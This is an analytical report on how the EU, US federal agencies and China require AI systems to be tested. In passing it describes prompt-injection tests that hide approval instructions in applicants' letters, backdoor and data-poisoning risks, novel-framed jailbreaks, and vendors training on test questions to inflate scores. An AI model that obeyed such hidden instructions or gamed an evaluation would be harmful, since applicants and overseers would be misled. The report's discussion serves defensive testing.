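Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties, including testing, in three situations. The first is when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, as when a bank rebrands a scoring system and offers it to smaller lenders, although a contract can divide the obligations differently. The second is when it substantially modifies a system that remains high-risk. The third is when it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, as when a bank uses a company-scoring tool to score individuals.

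A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the technical requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Moving a high-risk system from one high-risk use to another can therefore count as a substantial modification, even though the separate rule on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not high-risk before.

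Suppose the bank finds that the purchased system underrates young customers with short credit histories, and retrains it on the bank's own loan records. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the system still complies. Retraining changes the accuracy that the vendor declared, may weaken the system's resistance to manipulated applications, and adds data that the vendor never inspected. The bank will therefore need to test the retrained system to learn which duties it has, even though it had no duty to test the system it bought.

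If the modification is substantial, the bank must set thresholds, test against them, prepare the technical file and carry out a new conformity assessment. Article 43 requires the new assessment even if the bank remains the only user. Because credit scoring is not a biometric use, the bank can do the assessment itself.

Smaller changes may not make a bank a provider. If the instructions let each lender choose the score needed for approval, a bank that raises it is probably still using the system as intended. The vendor can also plan for retraining in its original assessment and document what will change. For many banks, asking for this in the contract may be cheaper than becoming a provider.

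The vendor is no longer the provider of the bank's version, but it has to help the bank. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The vendor can still protect its trade secrets.

Suppliers do not have to give this help if they have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception would be of little use to the vendor of a credit-scoring system, which is high-risk from the start, but it could matter a great deal for the customer-service assistant. If the software firm's terms rule out high-risk uses and the bank nevertheless uses the assistant to decide who qualifies for a loan, the bank becomes a provider and has to test a system it did not build, with no claim to the firm's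 help.

A company that supplies part of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider. If the vendor uses a laboratory's language model to read payslips, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. Since the vendor has to test how its system withstands attacks, the agreement should allow it to attack the model. Article 25 does not list the test results that the laboratory must hand over, so a small vendor may have to accept what a large laboratory offers. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Regulation 2026/1744 made breaches of these supplier duties, and of the original provider's duty to help, punishable by fines.

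### The postponement

The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, a year later than planned. They no longer cover machinery. Instead, the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit the AI Act's duties, including testing, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

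The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were late. Cooley reports that industry and member states had raised serious concerns, since companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. In *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick also describes technical standards as a major challenge that helped drive the extension. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

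The lack of standards is a better reason for delaying some duties than others. A provider that must demonstrate an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity would benefit from a standard that defines the term. But a vendor does not need one to choose a threshold, run a test and keep the report, and a bank does not need one to keep logs or suspend a dangerous system. The EU could have let those duties begin on time, but companies might then have built their procedures twice, and some countries would have had nobody ready to enforce the rules.

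A more serious objection to the 16-month postponement is that it widens the group of systems that may never have to comply. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the underlying obligations are unchanged. But the Act exempts systems released before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a whole type and model. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without ever running the tests in Article 9, and banks that use it are exempt from Article 26 as well. The exemption could also discourage a vendor from fixing a weakness if the repair would require a significant redesign. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

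The new dates are fixed and will apply whether or not the standards are ready. According to the recitals, the Commission should have supporting measures in place in good time, but the dates do not depend on this.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. For example, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could use in practice. As adopted, the law applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone systems. Manufacturers' duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026.

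For ordinary software, the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is a more definite release condition than anything in the AI Act. If the vendor's testers discover that an outdated component lets outsiders read loan applications, the vendor must fix it before selling the product. The rule is harder to apply to weaknesses in AI models. Prompt injection is a known weakness without a complete fix, so a strict reading would permanently bar the sale of a scoring system that reads applicants' letters with a language model. But the Act ties the requirement to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so a vendor could argue that its filters and limits leave no attack that would work in practice. No court has had to rule on that argument, because the requirement does not apply yet.

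A system can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under that law shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. Recital 77 of the AI Act says that the underlying risk assessment should consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning, so a search for ordinary software bugs would not be enough. The provider must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately and test for them under Article 9.

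The 2026 amendments kept this rule and copied it into Article 42 of the AI Act to make it more visible. The recitals state that the relationship between the two laws should not change. The shortcut will be of limited use to the bank that retrained its scoring system. The vendor's declaration describes the version the vendor sold, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not normally require a declaration for software that a company modifies only for its own use. The bank would have to show directly that its own version meets Article 15.

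## US federal agencies: a duty on the deployer

A US federal agency that buys a "high-impact" AI system has to test it, whatever testing the vendor has done. The required test mostly covers performance and rights, and hardly covers attacks. A bank that buys a comparable "high-risk" system in the EU has no general duty to test its security before using it. The US rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* by Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. It gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it.

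The memorandum, known as M-25-21, replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. It binds departments and independent regulators but not their vendors, and it does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing rules. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends largely on OMB. It was still current policy in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies on applying it to recruitment, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

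### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as someone's civil rights, health or access to housing. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, hiring and deciding who receives benefits. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a system does not meet the definition. The agency must normally publish a summary.

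Whether a system is high-impact depends heavily on the words "principal basis". Vought wrote that a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. OPM nevertheless concluded that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, reasoning that an official who independently reviews the data and logic behind a recommendation provides a separate justification for the decision. That is plausible if the review is independent. But a manager who receives AI summaries of 300 applicants may read only the 20 applications at the top of the list, in which case the AI has in effect rejected the other 280.

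The Biden administration used a broader test that covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on that policy, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one. That test would cover many more systems, including some that only find documents for staff.

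### What the test must show

Before deployment, an agency must test a high-impact system and prepare a plan for reducing its risks. Both the tests and the plan must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. OMB does not prescribe a test method, number of trials or pass mark. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk, a step with no equivalent in ETSI's standard.

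An agency that cannot see the vendor's code, model or data still has to test the system. Vought suggested querying the system and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

Only one of the seven minimum practices, ongoing monitoring, expressly mentions security, and monitoring begins after deployment. OMB lists deliberate manipulation of an AI system as a source of risk, so agencies have good reason to test for it. But OMB's definition of AI risk leaves out the security and confidentiality of training data and inputs.

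The main security check is separate. OMB's general policy on information systems requires an official to authorise a system before the agency operates it. OMB advises agencies to update this process for AI, but neither M-25-21 nor the companion memorandum on procurement requires a test for prompt injection or data poisoning. An agency could therefore complete both procedures without testing how the system handles documents containing malicious instructions.

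### Waivers, pilots and shutdown

An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. It also needs a plan for suspending a system that performs below an "appropriate level", which the agency itself decides. If the agency cannot reduce the risks properly, it must abandon the system.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year.

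The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in a directive that took effect in September 2026. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so DHS must still formally meet OMB's conditions before it skips a test. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects officials to find a justification anyway.

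### Using contracts to get access

OMB can give orders to agencies but not to their suppliers. In a second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), it therefore told agencies what to put in their contracts. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

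| Subject | What the agency should obtain or do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Get enough information from the vendor to complete it | Should |
| Competing bids | Test the proposed systems | Must, as far as practicable |
| Independent evaluation | Get the access and time to test, or closely monitor tests by the vendor | Must |
| Test data | Use data the agency has defined | Must |
| Secrecy of test data | Keep the data from the vendor | Should |
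| Vendor's own tests | Have the contract describe the procedures and let the agency share results internally | Must |
| New versions | Make the vendor meet performance standards first, or return to the old version | Encouraged |

These terms are more specific than the "support" that a system operator is due under ETSI's standard, but they leave some points for the agency and vendor to negotiate. An agency can share the vendor's results internally, but OMB does not expressly protect its right to send them to another agency considering the same product. The contract must describe how the vendor tests, though it does not necessarily oblige the vendor to hand over every result.

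### A benefits tool behind a closed door

Suppose a housing support agency buys a tool that reads applications and supporting letters, then recommends approval or refusal. The tool runs on the vendor's computers, and the agency can only send it files and read the answers. Deciding on benefits is on OMB's list, so the agency must test the tool unless it can show that the recommendations are not a principal basis for its decisions.

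The agency collects 1,000 old applications that experienced staff agree deserved approval, and runs them through the tool. The tool wrongly recommends refusing 50, fewer than the 70 that the original caseworkers wrongly refused. But its error rate is 20% for applicants who sent handwritten letters (20 of 100) and about 3% for everyone else (30 of 900). The agency would also need to test applications that deserved refusal, since a tool that approved everyone would make no errors on the first set.

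OMB does not specify whether 20% is too high. The agency might have staff read every application that includes a handwritten letter, then test the whole process again. The official who signs the risk acceptance has to decide whether that is enough.

When an agency tests a tool from outside, every test file goes to the vendor, which could train on those files and score well next time without improving the tool. The agency can keep the correct answers to itself, and Vought told agencies to bar vendors by contract from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. Testing a copy of the tool on the agency's own network would be safer, if the vendor agrees to supply one. Giving the vendor the test data and waiting for results is the weakest option, since the vendor then runs the test as well.

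To check security without access to the model's weights, testers could take 200 applications that deserve refusal, hide an instruction to recommend approval in each supporting letter, and count how many of the model's answers change. Querying the model is a poor way to find a backdoor, so the agency has to rely on the vendor's training data records for that.

The agency should also test its caseworkers. If it argues that they make the real decisions, it could add recommendations it knows to be wrong to their queues during a trial. It would then check the caseworkers' decisions to protect applicants. Caseworkers who approve nearly all the wrong recommendations are not reviewing them independently.

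### What agencies have reported

Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The consolidated inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies designated 445 as high-impact. They placed another 110 in a category for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial count from OMB's data file, gives these figures for pre-deployment testing of the 445:

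| Reported status of testing | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Established | 45 |
| In progress | 82 |
| Not stated | 318 |

An agency that left a blank may still have run the test. Some of the systems were not yet in use, so their tests were not yet due. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies had reported much more under the previous memorandum. By December 2024 they had completed impact assessments for over 80% of uses that could affect rights or safety, according to *AI in Action*, a federal summary of that year's inventories.

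Some agencies filled the gaps around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, had completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not finished. The Justice Department, DHS and several others had posted no update.

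DHS published its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes both disclosures and reversals. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired a tool it had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. It also moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although the reader had become operational in September 2025, and deleted the entries on the reader's safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity system without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already supplied.

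Formal waivers are rare by comparison. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 of the compliance plans due in September 2025. Most described a waiver process, but no agency confirmed having approved a waiver. In April 2026 FedScoop found one in the Department of Energy's inventory, for the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Agencies must justify, report and renew waivers, so they have little reason to request one when they can instead decide that a system is not high-impact. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded from the older risk categories. For more than half of these, the agencies' stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

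Agencies reported nearly all of this evidence themselves. In a review before M-25-21, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that only 10 of 23 agencies had met all the federal AI requirements it examined. That suggests some caution about entries marked complete.

### Is the deployer the right tester?

The housing agency knows things its vendor does not, such as how many applicants write by hand and what caseworkers do with a recommendation. It also decides whether the tool can close a case or only advise on one. A vendor could test the tool thoroughly on typed letters and never discover the 20% error rate. This is a strong reason to require the agency to test, but not a reason to make it the only tester.

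Many agencies may lack the staff to test AI systems. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016, and just under 3% mentioned AI skills. Even the Defense Department struggles, despite having a larger budget than most agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, found workforce problems in the department's oversight of responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled three of 10 authorised positions by February. An agency can hire outside testers, but it still needs someone who can tell a good test from a poor one. Many benefits offices could compare a tool's answers with old case files, but designing prompt injection attacks takes rarer skills.

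Agencies that buy the same model need not each test its general abilities. OMB tells them to reuse assessments of AI performance, and the General Services Administration runs USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can try major models. Each agency would still have to test its own documents, connections and permissions, but this would not duplicate other agencies' work.

Closed models are harder for agencies to test. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which Brookings had information, so agencies often depend on someone else for access. Contract terms can secure queries, testing time and records, but not access to the model's internals, so the vendor has to test as well.

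Another weakness, judging by the compliance record, is that the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether the testing duty applies. A reviewer within the agency may not be independent enough to correct this. When an agency claims that AI is not a principal basis for a decision, OMB could require evidence, starting with how often staff overrule the AI. The housing agency could get that figure from its trial.

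## China: an assessment before a public service opens

Before offering a chatbot or an image generator to the public in China, a company generally has to assess it, send the results to the government and let officials try it. The assessment mostly covers the content the service produces, with little on attacks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reported in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed this process by 31 October 2026.

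The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

### Who has to file

The Measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through a programming interface. The duty therefore falls on whoever offers the public service, even if another company trained the model. Companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt. If the bank in the running example were Chinese, it would not have to file an assistant that only its staff used.

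An assistant in the bank's customer app is a harder case, since a tool that answers questions about card fees has little power to shape public opinion, but officials seem to read the phrase broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It reports that the process generally applied to all public-facing generative AI and, according to industry anecdotes, sometimes to products meant only for businesses.

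Article 17 does not require companies to file before launch. It borrows a procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launching a service to file. For generative AI, the authorities added a second, much stricter procedure and began testing services before they opened. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice came first and that formal law-making may follow.

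### Filing and registration

A company that trains its own model and offers it to the public goes through the full filing, which ends with the national regulator. A company whose product directly calls a model that someone else has already filed only has to register with the local cyberspace office. According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, these registrants need not submit a security assessment report, but they still provide their blocked keywords, test questions, and accounts that officials can use to try the product.

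In the bank example, the assistant could take the shorter route if the software firm built it on a filed model without changing the model. If the firm trained the model further, it would no longer be calling the filed model directly, so it would probably need a full filing. Neither the CAC's notice nor the Guangzhou guide covers that case. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the first edition of the assessment standard, required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose a filed one.

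The shorter route saves much repeated work, but it relies on the model's assessment to cover the product, even though the laboratory did not assess the firm's instructions, help documents or payment connections. The firm also learns little about that assessment. Products must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, and a provider that sells access through a programming interface must document the service's limitations. The provider does not have to share its test results, so the firm knows that the model passed but not by how much.

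### What the assessors count

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first edition of the assessment standard, TC260-003, in February 2024. The second and current edition, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies by itself. However, its stated purpose is to support filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the organisations that helped draft it.

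Both editions list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism or pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical or financial information.

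Assessors then sample the training data and the model's answers and count how many are free of these risks:

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Difference between editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | None |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% | The 2025 edition requires this sample for each type of data, such as text or images |
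| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% | As above |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% | None |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% | The 2024 edition requires separate samples for keyword filters and for classification models |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | None |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | None |

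In the 2024 edition, all these thresholds were requirements. The 2025 edition keeps the 90% threshold and the 5% limit on data sources in its main text and moves the others to a methods appendix labelled "for reference".

The provider writes the questions itself. The main question bank needs at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by refusing every delicate topic. Providers are supposed to refresh the questions at least once a month. They also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they update weekly.

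The rest of the assessment concerns how the provider runs the service. Assessors check, for example, that users can complain, that parents can limit a child's time on a service meant for minors, and that users need no more than four clicks to stop the provider from training on their messages. A service that gives financial information needs protection suited to its risks, but the standard leaves the provider to work out what that means.

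### *Anquan*: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The standard's Chinese authors translated its title as "Basic security requirements". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" for most of the text because the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and seldom covers deliberate abuse or sabotage.

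The contents support the translators' choice. Every numerical mark in the table concerns content, and the 31 risks do not include a successful attack on the system, although a leak of private data could count as one. Four provisions of the 2025 edition deal with attacks more directly. They require providers to audit their software for vulnerabilities, inspect the model for backdoors, monitor inputs for malicious attacks such as injection, and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that run it.

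For the first three, the suggested method is to read the provider's plans, policies and logs. For the fourth, assessors check that the separation exists. Neither method requires anyone to attack the system, so a provider could show assessors a monitoring plan and a month of logs without ever finding out whether the monitor catches a hidden instruction. The backdoor inspection is still an improvement on the 2024 edition, which had no such provision.

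The refusal test comes closest to an attack because it uses questions meant to draw out prohibited content, but neither edition requires testers to try jailbreaks, such as presenting a forbidden question as a scene in a novel.

The assessment also leaves out what a model could help an attacker do. The 2024 edition told providers to pay attention to the risk that generative AI might write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for that risk. The 2025 edition dropped the passage.

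A Chinese assessment would therefore not include the bank's trial with 200 hostile payment references. If the bank applied the 90% mark to that trial, an assistant that resisted 197 of the attacks would score 98.5% and pass easily. But the mark allows one bad answer in ten, which is far too many for an assistant that can move money.

### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou guide and the 2024 edition together describe the full procedure:

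1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and obtains a filing form.
2. It assesses the service itself or hires an outside assessor.
3. It submits the assessment report with its keywords, test questions, data-labelling rules and user agreement. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with the service's added content filters and one without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service falls short, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again.
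5. The national regulator repeats the document review and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

Having both kinds of account is sensible because officials can then see whether the model has learned to avoid prohibited content or only has a filter in front of it. This fits the standard, which applies the 90% mark to the model's raw output.

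Failing a provision does not automatically end an application. Under the 2024 edition, the assessment report records a result for each provision, and a company that fails one can explain how it will comply later or show that another measure works as well. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the security and legal parts must sign the report. The 2025 edition has no such rules on reports or signatures.

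Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices, with Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For the full filing, Sheehan's reading fits the Guangzhou guide better, because no company gets a number until two levels of government have reviewed its service.

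The questions officials ask during their own tests are not public. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content mattered most, and some said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations. Companies could go through several rounds of retraining before officials were satisfied. An applicant quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* failed the first time without a clear reason and spent months on the process, which took "a bit of guessing and adjusting". The government publishes only the successful applications, so there is no reliable failure rate.

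### After launch

Providers must organise a new in-house assessment after every important update to a model. They must also amend the filing when its details change. In November 2026 the news outlet Yicai reported in a headline that Apple had extended the filing for its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops. The headline appeared beside the article *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

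Amendments appear to be rare. The CAC recorded one in September and October 2026, compared with 133 new filings. More than 1,100 services were already on the list, and their providers must have updated many of the models in those two months. Most updates probably get no more than an in-house assessment, and officials probably never test the new version before its release.

Officials can still inspect a service once it is running. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms on request, and officials can order them to suspend the service for a serious violation. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. During the campaign, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

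The number of approved services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year, from which the 2024 figures follow:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

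In the first ten months of 2026, registrations, the shorter route, outnumbered new filings by 520 to 497. A growing share of public products therefore reaches users without its own assessment report going to the government.

New rules also cover particular kinds of service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview, includes 2026 measures on AI that imitates human interaction, such as a virtual companion. The CAC's latest count includes one service of this kind and three that run on phones. For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 edition requires a built-in module that reviews content and regularly updates its keywords when the device is online.

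An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 provides for support for AI research and stronger "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", in the translation from Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, but it adds no test or pass mark. The amendment also raises fines, which may have more effect. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million (about $286,000) where the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million in the worst cases. A provider that neglects its duties can therefore face a larger fine after an attack that the pre-launch assessment would not have simulated.

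### Fixed marks and familiar questions

China sets a fixed pass mark, whereas the EU AI Act lets the provider choose its own threshold and ETSI's standard does not require one. A provider in China therefore knows the target before it starts, and an official can draw another sample and check the result, although 300 questions give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate. Pairing the two refusal marks is also good design, because useless models can score well on tests that reward only refusal.

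The 90% mark averages over all 31 risks, a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum 50 on terrorism and extremism, a model that gave a prohibited answer to all 50 would fail only 2.5% of the bank and could still pass comfortably. A separate mark for each risk would prevent this but would require more questions.

Companies can also train for the test. The 2025 edition suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and then retest it. This is a reasonable way to fix known problems, but the standard does not require providers to keep the questions used in the final assessment out of training, so a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions. Monthly updates help less than they might because the same staff can write new questions of the same type.

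The government's own tests are a better safeguard if officials use questions the company has never seen. Secret questions are harder to train for, but they also leave applicants unsure why they failed. Officials could tell a company which of the 31 risks caused the failure without revealing the questions.

Some evidence suggests that models from China behave in ways the assessment rewards. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36% and Baidu's 32%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused only 10%.

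Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the difference. Decades of censorship have also shaped the Chinese text on which models train. But the Chinese models refused far more than the others in English too, so the language of the training text probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the results don't show the effect of the current edition of the standard.

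The same study found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. A count of prohibited answers could miss this problem. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An assessor who knew the subject could mark that answer as false information, but a keyword filter for subversive content would probably let it through.

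## What a security assessment contains: the draft European standard

A full security assessment starts by identifying what an attacker could reach and ends with test attacks on the system itself. *prEN 18282* (2026), CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, sets the order of these steps and names the types of test. It is meant to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which lists attacks but does not specify tests.

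DIN, the German standards institute, describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that market high-risk systems or put them into service. The vendor of the credit-scoring system is a typical example. Suppose its product contains a scoring model, which the vendor trained on past loans, and a laboratory's language model, which reads applicants' letters and payslips. The bank buys the product and connects it to its own customer records.

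### Where the draft stands

CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft, *prEN 18282*, for formal comment (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026. The catalogue entry shows that this stage was due in August 2025 and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The German comment period ended on 15 July (DIN, 2026).

A draft normally goes to a formal vote after the enquiry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up AI standards, which lets them skip that vote if the enquiry goes well. They would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, vendors may have to work with a first edition that has known faults until the second edition fixes them.

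The standard will have legal effect only once it is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the AI Act and has it cited only if it is satisfied. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, so publication in January 2027 would leave less than eleven months for the review and for vendors to adapt.

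That schedule looks optimistic. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Of the standards for high-risk systems, only the one on quality management was out by October 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed the risk-management standard as still in development. Vendors will need that standard too, because prEN 18282 has no risk-management process of its own and feeds its findings into the general process.

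Anyone can read the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions for free, but the full text costs from €149.80 at DIN. A bank can easily afford that, but the price makes it harder for researchers and the public to check what a claim of conformity means. There are also complaints about how these standards are developed. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

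According to its contents list, DIN (2026) has a testing clause of about four pages, which is too short for detailed instructions on every attack, so testers will also need other sources. The free NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues describes the attacks and what each one requires of the attacker. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, also free, groups its tests by whether they examine the application, the model, the infrastructure or the data. The procedures below are common methods for the tests that the draft names.

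### From circumstances to defences

The vendor begins with the circumstances in which the system will operate. CEN and CENELEC use "circumstances" for short-term conditions, such as an end-of-month rush in which loan officers stop reading the files, and "environment" for lasting ones, such as a customer database that call-centre staff can edit. The vendor also lists the assets it has to protect, including its training data, the model's weights and the system prompt. An annex on AI-specific assets is normative, so a vendor must follow it to conform to the standard.

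The vendor next identifies vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in the system, and then the threats that could exploit them. This order makes sense because a vendor that starts by imagining attackers will find only the weaknesses those attackers would use. In their definitions, CEN and CENELEC also fill two gaps in Article 15 by defining a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and by covering direct and indirect prompt injection. A vendor following the draft would find it hard to overlook an indirect injection such as instructions hidden in an applicant's letter.

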